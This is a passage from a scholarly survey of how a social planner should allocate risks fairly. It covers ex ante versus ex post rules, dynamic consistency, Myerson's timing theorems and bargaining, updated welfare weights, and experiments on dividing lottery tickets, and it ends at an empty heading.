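Hammond's own version covers ethical decisions in general. An ethical theory must say which choices are acceptable at every point of every possible finite decision tree, must give consistent advice when part of a tree is considered separately, and must make that advice depend only on the consequences. These axioms imply independence. Adding continuity gives expected utility. Hammond then reaches a sum of individual welfares with two more assumptions:

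- Only each person's own chances matter, so it makes no difference whether people win and lose together.
- When a decision can affect only one person, the planner should do what is right for that person.

The argument from decision trees therefore does not count against ex post rules. Fleurbaey's equally-distributed equivalent rule maximises an expected value and satisfies the axioms about trees, but it violates both of these further assumptions, because its ranking can depend on whether people win together and on how well off unaffected people are.

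Even a prioritarian might accept Hammond's sum, because Hammond defines a person's welfare as whatever quantity the planner should maximise, on average, in decisions that affect only that person. The axioms alone do not stop a planner who adds up the expected logarithms of people's utilities from calling those logarithms welfare.

### Which premise to give up

Hammond and Harsanyi keep all three premises and accept independence. On their view, the mother is wrong to value the first flip, so she has no reason to want a second. Gustafsson (2022) also defends independence in *Money-Pump Arguments*. He argues that people who violate it would, in some possible sequence of choices, pay for something they could have kept for free, even if they knew the whole sequence in advance.

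Machina gives up separability. Gul and Lantto report his objection that Hammond's argument assumes for decision trees the same kind of separability that critics of expected utility have already rejected for single choices. These critics hold that a risk someone has borne remains relevant after it has passed, so the mother can tell Benjamin that he has had his chance. Epstein and Segal agree, and consider the case for dropping separability much stronger for a planner than for someone choosing for themselves, because a planner has to respect the process by which people won or lost. Such a planner needs a way to take the past into account, such as resolute choice, which means carrying out the original plan, or new weights for each person after the draw.

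As a compromise, Gul and Lantto accept that a past risk can affect a later choice if it has changed what the person can still get, since the person may then feel disappointed or elated. But if every option available now was also available at the start, and one of them was the best then, choosing it should still be acceptable, because nothing has been lost or gained. They prove that, for anyone whose choices in decision trees follow a single well-behaved ranking of lotteries, this weaker condition is equivalent to betweenness, the alternative to independence that rules out preferring the coin.

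Even this compromise supports Benjamin. At the start, his mother could have given Abigail the treat or flipped a coin, and the flip was best. After Abigail wins, both options are still open, so the weaker condition allows his mother to flip again. Gul and Lantto recognize the difficulty but set Machina's example aside in a footnote, because it involves fairness with indivisible prizes and may matter less to a theory of rational choice. That is reasonable for a theory of individual choice, but a planner who allocates indivisible goods cannot set fairness aside. The dispute is about whether it matters that Benjamin has already had an even chance.

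Karni gives up the rules for compound lotteries, because his planner cares about the stages of a lottery as well as its overall probabilities. The remaining possibility is to keep those rules and separability but give up dynamic consistency. A planner does this by applying an ex ante rule afresh at every point. The outcome then depends on whether the planner anticipates the reversal.

### Naive and sophisticated choice

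A naive planner follows whichever plan looks best at the moment, without asking whether they will later depart from it. Gustafsson distinguishes this from myopic choice, in which a person treats each decision as if it were the only one they would ever make. A sophisticated planner predicts their later choices by working backwards from the end of the decision tree, then picks the best plan among those they would carry out.

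In the health and money example, the naive planner flips the coin intending to carry out the plan worth 49. Once Ann has won, the planner unexpectedly prefers to give Bob all the money, and so carries out a plan that was worth only 42.25 at the start. The sophisticated planner foresees that the loser will get all the money and therefore values the flip at 42.25. Giving Ann the health directly would be worse, because Bob would then get the money and the product would be 30. The sophisticated planner therefore also flips the coin and gives the loser all the money.

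The naive and sophisticated planners behave differently if another option is available. Suppose the planner could instead give Ann and Bob a utility of 6.6 each for certain, with a product of 43.56. The naive planner refuses, expecting 49 from the flip, and ends up with the plan worth 42.25. The sophisticated planner accepts. This planner never abandons an adopted plan, but their judgments are still dynamically inconsistent, because they would prefer to flip the coin and split the money if they could trust themselves to do it.

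A sophisticated planner therefore has a reason to limit their own later choices, for example by paying out the money before the flip. Doing so would be worth sacrificing up to half a unit of utility per person, the difference between expecting 7 and expecting 6.5. The naive planner sees no need for it, and everyone can lose as a result. Trautmann and Wakker suggest that organisations can make such commitments, for instance through contracts that keep people in a team even when a colleague gets the more attractive project. Epstein and Segal think dynamic inconsistency, such as repeatedly overturning draws, would probably destroy the planner's credibility.

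Foresight helps Machina's mother only if the flipping has to stop. Suppose she has time for ten flips before bedtime. She knows that she will want another flip after each of the first nine, so only the tenth can decide who gets the treat. If flipping is even slightly tiresome, a sophisticated mother waits until just before bedtime and flips once. Without a deadline, she has no last flip to reason backwards from.

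A planner who wants to use a coin to be fair should also decide which child has heads before anyone sees how it landed, because deciding afterwards would simply be choosing the winner. Critics call this an irrational aversion to information. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that the planner avoids information only where it would defeat the purpose of the flip. Knowing how the coin landed would not help the mother find a more deserving child.

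A sophisticated planner may also never hold a fair draw. Bradley and Stefánsson describe a choice between giving a good to one person outright and tossing a coin for it between two others, where the toss slightly reduces the good's value to the winner. Suppose the good is worth 1 to Carol, and 0.98 to Ann or Bob after the toss, and the planner adds up the square roots of expected utilities. Tossing the coin gives Ann and Bob an expected utility of 0.49 each and scores 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, while giving the good to Carol scores 1. But once the coin has landed, giving the good to the winner scores only about 0.99. The naive planner therefore tosses the coin and then gives the good to Carol, who wasn't in the draw. The sophisticated planner foresees this and gives Carol the good without tossing the coin.

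Ann and Bob never have a real chance with either planner. Bradley and Stefánsson find this conclusion too pessimistic, because people do settle such matters by tossing a coin and usually stick to the result. They think a sophisticated planner can have a good reason to honour the toss, since ignoring it would take away the benefit Ann and Bob received from having a chance.

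## How deciding late can leave everyone worse off

In the health and money example, the planner's change of mind after the flip lowers what both Ann and Bob could expect at the start. Gustafsson shows that the problem extends beyond that example and the Nash product. In some sequences of choices, any prioritarian planner who judges each choice afresh will lower what everyone could expect at the start.

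### A loss from two riskless choices

Suppose a fair coin lands before the planner has to do anything. After heads, the planner can give Ann and Bob utilities of (1, 1) or (1.6, 0.5). After tails, the options are (1, 1) and (0.5, 1.6). Nothing is uncertain by then, so a planner who uses the Nash product compares 1 × 1 = 1 with 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 and chooses (1, 1) either way. Before the toss, there were four possible plans:

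| Plan | Ann's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the equal outcome | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The unequal outcome after heads only | 1.3 | 0.75 | 0.975 |
| The unequal outcome after tails only | 0.75 | 1.3 | 0.975 |
| Always the unequal outcome | 1.05 | 1.05 | **1.1025** |

Ann and Bob both expect more from the last plan than from what the planner does, and at the start the planner's own formula also ranks it best. The plan is an exchange in which each person accepts ending up with 0.5 if the coin goes against them in return for 1.6 if it goes their way. The middle rows show that carrying out the exchange for only one result of the coin toss is worse than not carrying it out at all. Once the coin has landed, only one half of the exchange is left to carry out, and the planner will not take 0.5 from one person to give the other 0.6.

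Gustafsson's construction works for every strictly concave function. Raising someone from 0.5 to 1 adds more to the prioritarian sum than raising someone from 1 to 1.5, so the planner still rejects the unequal outcomes when the larger utility is slightly above 1.5. Any value above 1.5 gives both people a higher expected utility under the rejected plan. A planner who adds the square roots of utilities rejects the unequal outcomes if the larger utility is below about 1.67, and one who uses the Nash product rejects them if it is below 2. A maximin planner rejects them however large it is. A planner who adds up utilities chooses the unequal outcomes, because their total is 2.1 rather than 2.

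Every planner who chooses (1, 1) violates what Gustafsson calls the weak sequential ex ante Pareto principle, which rules out a plan if the planner could follow another that gives everyone a higher expected utility. Ex ante rules satisfy the ordinary principle for single choices, but Gustafsson sees no good reason to accept that principle and reject the sequential one. The violation may even be worse for an ex ante planner, because defenders of ex post rules have already decided to judge by final outcomes.

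A sophisticated planner foresees choosing (1, 1) on both branches but cannot prevent the loss, because there is no earlier choice to change. One could object that the better plan was never available, because this planner would not have carried it out. Gustafsson replies that only the planner's own rule prevents this, and that rule is what we are assessing. This seems right, since a utilitarian in the same position could carry out the plan. Gustafsson also thinks people can intend to do something they know they won't do, even if the intention is irrational. Resolute choice would avoid the loss, though he has separate objections to it.

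### Myerson's two theorems

Gustafsson's planner has only two options on each branch. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, considered choices from a whole set of feasible utilities. Suppose the planner does not yet know which set will be available, S (with probability λ) or T. A planner who waits picks a list of people's utilities from whichever set turns up. A planner who decides early picks a list s from S and a list t from T, one for each case, which gives people expected utilities of λs + (1 − λ)t. Let λS + (1 − λ)T be the set of all such combinations.

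A choice rule f selects one list, f(S), from every set S. The sets are convex, so that the planner can randomise between any two options, and the planner can always lower someone's utility. Prettenthaler (2008), in *Catastrophic Risk and Egalitarian Principles for Risk Transfer Mechanisms*, restates Myerson's theorems using conditions like these:

- Pareto optimality. No list in S gives everyone more than f(S) does.
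- Linearity. f(λS + (1 − λ)T) = λf(S) + (1 − λ)f(T), so everyone expects the same whether the planner decides early or late.
- Concavity. f(λS + (1 − λ)T) ≥ λf(S) + (1 − λ)f(T) for every person, so nobody expects less if the planner decides early.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives. If some options disappear but the selected one remains, the planner still selects it.

Myerson's first theorem is that a linear and Pareto optimal rule must be utilitarian, meaning that it maximises a weighted sum of utilities, with the same weights for every set. The second theorem replaces linearity with the weaker condition of concavity and adds independence of irrelevant alternatives. The rule must then be either utilitarian or egalitarian. An egalitarian rule gives everyone the largest possible equal gain, measured on scales fixed in advance.

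The first theorem depends on the rates at which the planner can trade one person's utility for another's. In a convex set, every Pareto optimal list maximises some weighted sum, and the weights correspond to those rates. If the rates at f(S) and f(T) differ, Ann and Bob can both gain from an exchange in which each gives up utility in the case where a unit given up adds more to the other's utility. Under the general condition in *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025), a plan is efficient ex ante only if a single list of positive weights supports its outcome in every state. To avoid missing such exchanges for any pair of sets, a linear rule must use the same weights for all of them.

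Prettenthaler connects this with Harsanyi's theorem by showing that a planner whose ranking of utility lists satisfies independence also chooses linearly. If b is the best list in S and d the best in T, independence makes the mixture of b and d at least as good as the same mixture of any other pair of lists from S and T. Ex post maximin satisfies dynamic consistency, but linearity is stricter because it also rules out any difference between ex ante and ex post choices.

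### Bargaining before or after the facts are known

Suppose Ann and Bob will share eight hours on a machine tomorrow. One of them will have urgent work, and it is equally likely to be either. An hour is worth 1 to the person with urgent work and ¼ to the other. If Ann has the urgent work, the feasible utilities satisfy u₁ + 4u₂ ≤ 8, where u₁ is her utility and u₂ is Bob's. If Bob has it, they satisfy 4u₁ + u₂ ≤ 8. Neither utility can be negative, and each person's fallback utility is zero.

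If they wait until they know whose work is urgent, Nash bargaining, which maximises the Nash product, gives each of them four hours. Their utilities are then (4, 1) or (1, 4), an average of 2.5 each. If they bargain beforehand, they can agree that whoever has urgent work gets all eight hours. Each then has an even chance of 8 or 0, an expected utility of 4, and no other agreement gives a higher Nash product.

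| Rule | Expected utility of each if they decide late | Expected utility of each if they decide early |
|---|---|---|
| Nash bargaining | 2.5 | 4 |
| Egalitarian | 1.6 | 4 |
| Sum | 4 | 4 |

Waiting leaves both Ann and Bob worse off because the trade-offs differ. At (4, 1), Ann would have to give up 4 units of utility for Bob to gain one, and at (1, 4) the roles are reversed. An early agreement lets each give up hours when they have little use for them. Waiting does even more harm under the egalitarian rule, which equalises their utilities at 1.6 by giving most of the hours to the person who benefits less from them.

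De Clippel, Fanning and Rozen (2020), in *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information*, show that in problems with smooth trade-offs, a contract that applies Nash bargaining separately in each state is almost always inefficient at the time of bargaining. In their example, a laptop manufacturer and a chip supplier will share a profit of $9 million, $12 million or $15 million, depending on whether each firm's parts are old or new. Each firm knows about its own parts and thinks the other's are equally likely to be old or new. The manufacturer is risk-neutral, while the supplier's utility is the square root of the money it receives.

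Nash bargaining in each state gives the supplier a third of the profit. A supplier with an old chip therefore gets $4 million if the manufacturer's components are old and $3 million if they are new. A fixed payment of $3.5 million would remove this risk, and the firms can arrange the payments so that the manufacturer expects as much as before. The improvement is worth only about $18,000 to this supplier, whereas waiting makes Ann and Bob each lose three-eighths of what they could have expected.

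People who judge by final outcomes need not see any of this as a loss. The early agreement about the machine leaves one person with 8 and the other with nothing, so a planner who applies the Nash product ex post prefers to give them four hours each. Prettenthaler makes this objection to Myerson's example of two people who would rather toss a coin between (0, 10) and (10, 0) than have (4, 4). He doubts that a true egalitarian would call the result equitable. The early agreement must also be binding, because a planner who applies the Nash product again after learning that Ann's work is urgent will give Bob half the hours.

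### When one person would rather wait

Nash bargaining can also make people disagree about when to decide. Suppose Ann and Bob will face one of two equally likely cases tomorrow. In the first, they can divide 2 units of utility between them, so u₁ + u₂ ≤ 2. In the second, they receive separate benefits worth up to 10 to Ann and up to 1 to Bob, so u₁ ≤ 10 and u₂ ≤ 1. Again, utilities cannot be negative and the fallbacks are zero.

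If Ann and Bob bargain after they know which case it is, they reach (1, 1) or (10, 1), so Ann expects 5.5 and Bob 1. If they bargain beforehand, Ann already expects 5 from the second case, and the product of their expected utilities is highest when Bob gets both units in the first. Their expected utilities are then (5, 1.5), and the product is 7.5 instead of 5.5. Bob therefore prefers to bargain beforehand, while Ann prefers to wait, so Nash bargaining violates concavity. Myerson's second theorem implies this violation, because Nash bargaining satisfies the other two conditions and is neither utilitarian nor egalitarian.

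A utilitarian planner who gives Ann and Bob equal weight does not care how they divide the 2 units. The timing of the decision therefore does not affect their expectations only if the planner breaks this tie the same way early and late. *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* (Bachi and Rachmilevitch, 2022) completes Myerson's first theorem for two people by identifying exactly which rules are linear and Pareto optimal.

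The egalitarian rule satisfies concavity here only because it wastes utility. If the planner waits, Ann and Bob get 1 each in either case, although in the second Ann could have 10 without Bob getting less. Deciding early gives them 1.5 each, so both prefer it. Myerson's Pareto condition permits this waste because it excludes a list of utilities only when everyone could have more. If the planner lets Ann have what Bob cannot use, their expected utilities are (5, 1.5) if the planner decides early and (5.5, 1) if the planner waits, as with Nash bargaining, and Ann again prefers to wait.

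Prettenthaler's main example has the same feature. A disaster has a 5 per cent chance of happening. Under one set of building regulations, Ann and Bob will have utilities of 500 and 1,000 if there is no disaster, and 1,000 and 400 if there is. Afterwards, the planner can leave things as they are or use transfers to give them 500 each. Never making transfers is the best plan by maximin, with expected utilities of 525 for Ann and 970 for Bob. But if the disaster happens, a maximin planner will make the transfers, because they raise the lowest utility from 400 to 500. If the planner makes no transfers when there is no disaster, since they would only hurt Bob, the expected utilities are 500 and 975. The change of mind lowers Ann's expected utility by 25, although she had the worse prospects, and raises Bob's by 5.

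An ex post maximin planner would plan the transfers from the start. Prettenthaler concludes that a society that gives priority to the worst-off victims can be dynamically consistent in this way, but cannot leave people free to take whatever risks they like. Even if everyone bought the insurance they wanted, the society might still have to set aside extra funds for those victims.

### Rules that remove the reason to wait

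A person who expects to gain from delay has a reason to hold out. Perles and Maschler's *The super-additive solution for the Nash bargaining game* develops a rule for two people under which both always prefer an immediate agreement. The rule is neither utilitarian nor egalitarian, so by Myerson's second theorem it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Non-existence of super-additive solutions for 3-person games* (1982) proves that the rule's axioms contradict one another for three people, so the rule does not extend to larger groups.

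The relative utilitarian rule divides each person's gain by the largest gain they could have and adds up the results. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency of the relative utilitarian* (2018) derives the rule from Nash's axioms, with independence of irrelevant alternatives replaced by a weaker form of linearity. In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2024) interprets the central axiom as a kind of dynamic consistency. On this reading, an arbitrator plans what to choose from each set that might arise, and the plan's expected utilities must be the solution for the expected set.

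The rule can still lose its advantage if the planner recalculates the scales later. Before Ann and Bob know whose work is urgent, each can expect at most 5 from the machine, so their utilities count equally and the hours go to whoever has urgent work. If Ann turns out to have the urgent work, the largest possible gains are 8 for her and 2 for Bob. On these new scales, an hour adds one-eighth to the total whether Ann or Bob gets it, so the planner no longer has a reason to give Ann all the hours.

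Timing can matter less when people know what is feasible and only their fallbacks are uncertain. Suppose Ann and Bob have 10 units of utility to divide, Bob's fallback is 0, and Ann's is equally likely to be 0 or 4. If they wait, Nash bargaining gives them (5, 5) or (7, 3), an average of (6, 4). If they bargain early, using Ann's expected fallback of 2, they also get (6, 4). Chun (2021), in *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems*, characterises a family of linear rules for such problems that includes both Nash bargaining and the egalitarian rule.

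## Letting past chances count in later decisions

A planner who applies an ex ante rule afresh after every chance event can carry out a plan that everyone would have rejected at the start. The planner avoids this by dropping separability and judging each later option together with what would have happened on the branches that chance has ruled out.

### Updated weights

Epstein and Segal turn this idea into a formula. Suppose that prospect q had probability α at the start and that chance has now ruled it out. If V was the planner's original measure of value, the planner should now rank each remaining option p by

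V*(p) = V(αq + (1 − α)p).

A plan with q on one branch and p on the other had this value at the start, so the rankings before and after the draw cannot conflict.

In the example with one unit of health and two units of money, the planner maximises the product of expected utilities, and Ann has won the toss for the health. Had Bob won, the plan would have given Ann 2 and Bob 12. An option that now gives them u₁ and u₂ is therefore worth ½(u₁ + 2) × ½(u₂ + 12). Leaving out constants that do not affect the ranking, this is

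V* = u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂.

| What the planner does with the money | Utilities of Ann and Bob | Product alone | Updated function |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit each | 12 and 2 | 24 | **172** |
| Both units to Bob | 10 and 3 | **30** | 156 |

The planner now keeps to the even split. Ann's utility gets the larger extra weight because Bob would have had more on the lost branch. At the even split, a small gain in utility counts equally for Ann and Bob, so the planner has no reason to move a unit of money that is worth 2 to Ann and only 1 to Bob. The planner would still keep the split even if the loser would have received all the money on the lost branch. The lost utilities would then be 3 for Ann and 10 for Bob, and (u₁ + 3)(u₂ + 10) is 180 for the split and 169 for the alternative.

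The same method stops Machina's mother after one flip, because it counts the chance that Benjamin has already had, but it does not stop her from holding draws for other things. The updated function is still quadratic, so it meets the conditions of Epstein and Segal's theorem, including the preference for randomisation. Suppose that after the planner splits the money, Ann has a utility of 12 and Bob has 2, and an unexpected gift arrives that would add 1 to the utility of either. Under the formula (u₁ + 2)(u₂ + 12), giving the gift to either person scores 210 and tossing a coin for it scores 210.25. The planner therefore tosses a coin, even though Ann already has more than Bob.

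### Resolute choice and risks already borne

The philosopher Edward McClennen reached a similar result without new weights. His resolute chooser adopts the plan that is best at the start and then carries it out. Gustafsson mentions several ways to understand this. A resolute planner might still think, after the toss, that Bob should have all the money, but follow the plan anyway. They might have made it impossible for themselves to do anything else, though a means of commitment is not always available. Or adopting the plan might change the value of the outcomes, so that splitting the money is best. Gustafsson allows that people's own preferences may change in this way, but finds it implausible that the moral value of an outcome depends on whether somebody adopted a plan.

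Machina's defence does not depend on anyone adopting a plan. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) quotes him as writing that a risk someone has borne is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", rather than irrelevant. On this view, Benjamin has used up his chance, much as he might have eaten half of the treat.

Trautmann and Wakker find this idea convincing when applied to fairness. In their example, a random device decides whether a responder or a passive player gets a whole pie. The responder can accept the result or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. If the passive player wins, the responder loses nothing by rejecting, and may want to if she dislikes unequal outcomes. But she also has a reason to accept, because she had an even chance of winning the pie.

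It is harder to show that rationality requires or forbids counting past risks. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* argues that, for individuals who violate independence, the answer depends on their aims. If they aim to have the best prospect among those still open, they should choose afresh at each point, and can rationally depart from the original plan. If they aim to have faced the best prospect among those open at the start, they should stick to the plan. Hammond's argument for independence assumes that a person should both choose afresh and stick to the plan, but neither aim supports both requirements. The paper finds the second aim intuitively implausible for an individual. It also warns that if attitudes to prospects count as aims in their own right, instrumental rationality can't rule out even violations of state dominance. For example, someone tossing a coin to decide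 which of two friends gets some candy might refuse a free extra piece that only one of them could win, just to keep their prospects equal.

For a planner, then, the case for counting past risks has to be moral. Bradley and Stefánsson base theirs on the benefit of having had a chance, which a planner would take away by ignoring the toss. A planner who foresees this reason does not need to bind themselves in advance or act against their own judgment later, because following the result of the toss will still be the best thing to do. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz calls this combination of foresight and resoluteness "wise choice". Bradley and Stefánsson do not extend the argument to people who are averse to risk or to unknown odds in their own affairs, because they see no lasting benefit that would give such a person a reason to act on the earlier assessment after learning more.

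They also mention Ittay Nissan-Rozen's explanation that the winner of the toss owns the good and the loser no longer has any claim to it. This works well for a single treat but does less to settle the health and money example, where under either option Ann keeps the health she won, and the question is whether she also has a right to half the money.

### Bygones in collective choice

Hayashi (2011), in *Consistent updating of social welfare functions*, argues that a planner should take the past into account even if individuals should treat it as sunk. He starts from Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In his example, each has 2 units of food in summer. The ant saves one unit for winter, while the grasshopper eats both. In the ancient version, the ant keeps the saved unit, and in Disney's version, the ants take the grasshopper in.

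Splitting the unit equally seems fair if the planner looks only at winter, but over both seasons the ant would then have eaten 1.5 units and the grasshopper 2.5. Anyone who thinks the ant should keep the food has to mention the summer to explain why. Hayashi points out that courts routinely consider the past, since a judge who awards compensation has to work out what happened and what could have happened instead.

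But Hayashi also thinks that a planner who follows an old plan only because it is the plan is a "slave" of the past. So in addition to dynamic consistency, he requires the updated ranking to satisfy the principles that the planner accepted at the start, so that the planner can defend that ranking in its own right. Some familiar principles fail this test, including anonymity, which requires that swapping people's names make no difference. The updated ranking violates anonymity because people were treated differently in the past.

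The rules that pass, given some further axioms, are weighted sums of expected utilities and rules that maximise

−Σᵢ aᵢe^(−λUᵢ),

where Uᵢ is person i's expected utility, aᵢ is that person's weight, and a higher λ means more aversion to inequality. After a chance event, the planner reduces the weight of anyone who had good prospects on the lost branch and multiplies λ by the probability that the branch actually reached had at the start. In the case of the single dose, suppose λ is 2 and the weights are equal. After Ann wins the toss, λ falls to 1 and Bob's weight falls to about 0.37 of Ann's. Leaving out a common factor, giving Ann the dose scores −0.74, another toss −0.83, and giving it to Bob −1.14.

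Within this family, a dynamically consistent planner must use a weighted sum to ignore what might have happened. Even a weighted sum may not be enough, because if people began with different beliefs, the planner has to multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to the event that occurred. Suppose Ann gave heads a probability of 0.6 and Bob gave it 0.4. If their weights were equal before the toss, Ann's must be 1.5 times Bob's after heads. Making the better guess hardly seems to justify giving Ann's welfare more weight, which is another reason to distrust agreement that rests on different beliefs.

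### A couple and a lost job offer

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant gives an example in which counting lost chances seems natural to some people and perverse to others. Alice and Bob are married and are deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. If those were the only options, they would choose Boston, because Bob's preference is stronger. But Bob has an 80 per cent chance of a job offer in California, which would be much better for him and about as good as Boston for Alice. They agree to go to California if the offer comes and to Atlanta if it doesn't.

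Garrabrant does not give utilities, but the following numbers fit the story if the couple maximise the product of their expected utilities.

| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 4 | **8** |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.2 | **18.04** |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.8 | 17.6 |

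The possibility of California reverses their choice between the other two cities, which violates independence. If the offer then falls through, someone might try to exploit them by charging a penny to switch them to Boston. Garrabrant thinks they would refuse, because Bob did so well on the California branch that he can accept a loss on this one. Even if the couple never discussed what to do without the offer, Garrabrant thinks they could still choose Atlanta, since they would have agreed on it if they had considered the question in advance.

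One could object that Bob has now lost both California and Boston, and that fairness should favour whoever had the bad luck. Under an ex post rule, or an ex ante rule applied afresh, the couple would go to Boston.

Other critics say the couple have missed a better agreement, because both could gain if Bob compensated Alice for moving to Boston. A transfer of 1.5 units of utility, for example, would leave them with 3.5 and 2.5 instead of the 3 and 1 they get in Atlanta. Garrabrant accepts that if they could transfer utility freely at a fixed rate, they should maximise the sum and use transfers to divide it. He chose a decision as large as where to live because people can't easily compensate each other for it. The example therefore depends on a good that is hard to divide or trade, as Diamond's did.

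Another reply is to redescribe the outcomes, as Broome does with the dose. "Atlanta after losing the offer" would be a different outcome from "Atlanta when there was never an offer to lose", so the couple could satisfy independence. With these numbers, however, the description has to include how likely the offer was. If its chance had been 20 per cent, the plan with Boston would have scored 10.4 and the plan with Atlanta 7.84, so the couple should go to Boston even though they would have lost the same offer. Redescribing the outcomes makes the choice formally consistent with expected utility theory, but the couple still have to remember the odds.

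Some critics deny that a couple has preferences. In their view, Alice and Bob have a possibly useful rule for making decisions together, and nobody should expect it to meet the standards of rational preference or treat it as an alternative to those standards. Garrabrant asks why Bob can have preferences if the couple can't. Either way, the couple still have to choose a city, and calling their ranking a decision rule does not settle whether Bob's lost chance should count.

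### Where the account begins

To reconstruct an agreement they never made, the couple have to decide when they would have made it. Before Bob applied for the job, Alice might have had an equally good chance of a career elsewhere. If that chance counts too, they may owe each other nothing. Any planner who counts past chances must also decide how far back to go.

In his reply to Diamond, Harsanyi asked why an official's lottery should be fairer than the "great biological lottery" of birth. Suppose one of two people must go to war, and they differ only in that one has green eyes and the other blue. A rule that drafts whoever has green eyes seems arbitrary, but each person had the same chance of green eyes before birth. Birth has therefore already served as a lottery, and a second one seems unnecessary.

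Epstein and Segal reply that, under their theory, randomising is better only when the options are equally good now. If society already had the rule about green eyes and counted birth as the draw, it would not be indifferent afterwards about whom to draft. If it is indifferent, it has not counted birth as the draw, and a lottery is better than the rule. They apply the same reasoning to another of Harsanyi's examples, in which the state uses genetic engineering to reallocate people's genes at random. If nature's draw was fair, a second draw adds nothing, just as a second coin toss would add nothing to a fair first one.

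Epstein and Segal also use this argument against utilitarians. Suppose organ transplants are free and safe, and someone's kidneys fail. The state could leave things as they are, or pick a random person and force the two to exchange organs. A utilitarian who thinks it equally good for either of them to be the healthy one has no preference between these policies. Epstein and Segal's planner prefers to leave things alone, because chance has already determined who is healthy and the two people no longer have equal rights to healthy organs.

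This answer is consistent, but it has an unwelcome implication if the starting point is birth. Suppose that before birth Ann and Bob each had an even chance of a life worth 12 or 2, and Ann got the better one. The numbers are the same as in the health and money example, so a planner who counts birth as a fair draw would toss a coin for an unexpected gift instead of giving it to Bob. Someone born with a severe disability would, like Benjamin, already have had their chance. Few people who care about equality would accept this. Epstein and Segal do not commit themselves to it, because their theory leaves open the starting time and the weights people have then, which determine whether Bob has a claim.

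Gustafsson argues that no starting point is satisfactory. The first point in a decision tree has no special moral status, because whoever drew the tree could have begun it earlier. Starting from the first choice that each decision-maker ever faces also fails, in the case where a coin lands before anyone chooses between (1, 1) and an unequal outcome. Suppose Ann decides after heads and Bob after tails, and neither has faced a choice before. Each counts chances only from after the toss, so both choose (1, 1) and again fail to follow the plan that would have given each person an expected utility of 1.05.

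Starting at the beginning of time gives everyone the same starting point and avoids this loss. But many people alive now might never have existed if history had gone differently. Ann has an expected level of well-being at the beginning of time only if she has a level of well-being in every possible history, including those in which she never exists. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey have suggested counting non-existence as zero well-being, or using each person's expected well-being given that they exist. Gustafsson doubts that someone who never lives can have any level of well-being, and the second suggestion again gives each person a different starting point.

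Very early starting points cause another problem under Hayashi's formula, because λ shrinks in proportion to the probability of the branch that the planner has reached. A planner who started with λ = 2 and has reached a branch that had one chance in a thousand now has λ = 0.002. If everyone had equal prospects on the lost branches, this planner almost exactly adds up utilities. They still prefer tossing a coin for the dose to giving it to Ann, but would give up almost nothing to do so. The chance of arriving at any particular present from the beginning of time is far smaller, so a planner who counts every past chance ends up very close to Harsanyi's sum.

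Gustafsson's other objection applies wherever the account begins. After heads, the resolute planner gives Ann 1.6 and Bob 0.5 when each could have had 1, although nothing is uncertain any more. Gustafsson sees no reason why expectations formed before the coin landed should still matter, and thinks that a planner who acts on them has given up priority for the worse off. Machina would answer that Bob accepted a risk and has borne it. That answer is more persuasive if Bob agreed to the plan than if a planner imposed it on him or he was born with the risk.

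### Newcomers and lost records

Epstein and Segal's theorem covers only a fixed population, so it does not determine how to treat people who arrive after a draw. Suppose Ann wins the toss for the dose, Carol then joins the waiting list, and an unexpected second dose turns up. The planner adds the square roots of expected utilities and takes into account that Bob had an even chance of the first dose. If Carol counts as having had no chance, the planner gives her the second dose outright, even though Bob has just lost a fair draw. If she counts as having had the same chance as Bob, perhaps because she lost a similar draw in another town, she and Bob get even odds. To treat Carol fairly, the planner therefore has to know her history and decide which parts of it are relevant.

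The updated rule depends on how Ann got the health, which sometimes nobody knows. If she received it in a fair draw, the rule splits the money evenly. If an earlier official gave it to her as a favour, there is no lost branch to count, and the planner should give all the money to Bob, since 30 is more than 24. Ann and Bob may be in the same position in both cases, so a planner without a record of the draw cannot tell which choice is right. Ann also has a reason to say there was a draw, and Bob to deny it.

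Under Epstein and Segal's rule, the planner can update the weights after each chance event and then discard the details, because the current weights are the only information about the past that later decisions require. In the health and money example, these are the 12 and the 2 in the updated function. An official or program handling the case later needs only those numbers, but cannot use them to check whether the earlier draws were fair.

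## What people choose when they allocate chances

Under the updated rules, a planner has to remember the chances people have already had and lost. In experiments where subjects divide lottery tickets between strangers, most subjects do not count such chances.

### Dividing tickets before and after a draw

*When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) reports a set of experiments with 702 subjects at the University of California, San Diego. Twenty tickets were divided between two poor Kenyan families, A and B, and the family with the winning ticket received $10. A computer had already given out ten tickets, and the subject divided the other ten. Subjects saw photographs of possible recipients but did not learn which family was which, so they had no reason to favour either.

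If the computer has given all ten of its tickets to A, a subject who wants equal chances gives the other ten to B. When subjects decided before the draw, about two-thirds of their choices evened out the overall chances.

The experimenters then surprised subjects by telling them that the winning ticket was among the ten they had handed out, and let them divide those ten again. Subjects who had so far decided only before draws changed 68 per cent of their allocations, usually to five tickets each. Across the four main versions of the experiment, which had 239 subjects, subjects first equalised the overall chances and then switched to an even split of their own tickets in 44 per cent of decisions, and equalised the overall chances and kept that allocation in another 17 per cent. The pattern was much the same among subjects who had already made decisions both before and after draws.

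If the computer gave all its tickets to A, the even split raises A's overall chance to ¾ and lowers B's to ¼, because A is certain to win if the winning ticket is one of the computer's and has an even chance otherwise. Subjects who revise this way grant the second coin flip that the mother in Machina's example refuses.

These choices would reveal little if subjects were indifferent about who got the tickets and divided them evenly to break a tie. Andreoni and colleagues therefore offered some subjects a larger prize if they moved all ten tickets to the family they had given fewer. Indifferent subjects would have accepted the offer, but subjects turned down an extra ten cents 75 per cent of the time and an extra $5 almost half the time.

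### Plans and commitments

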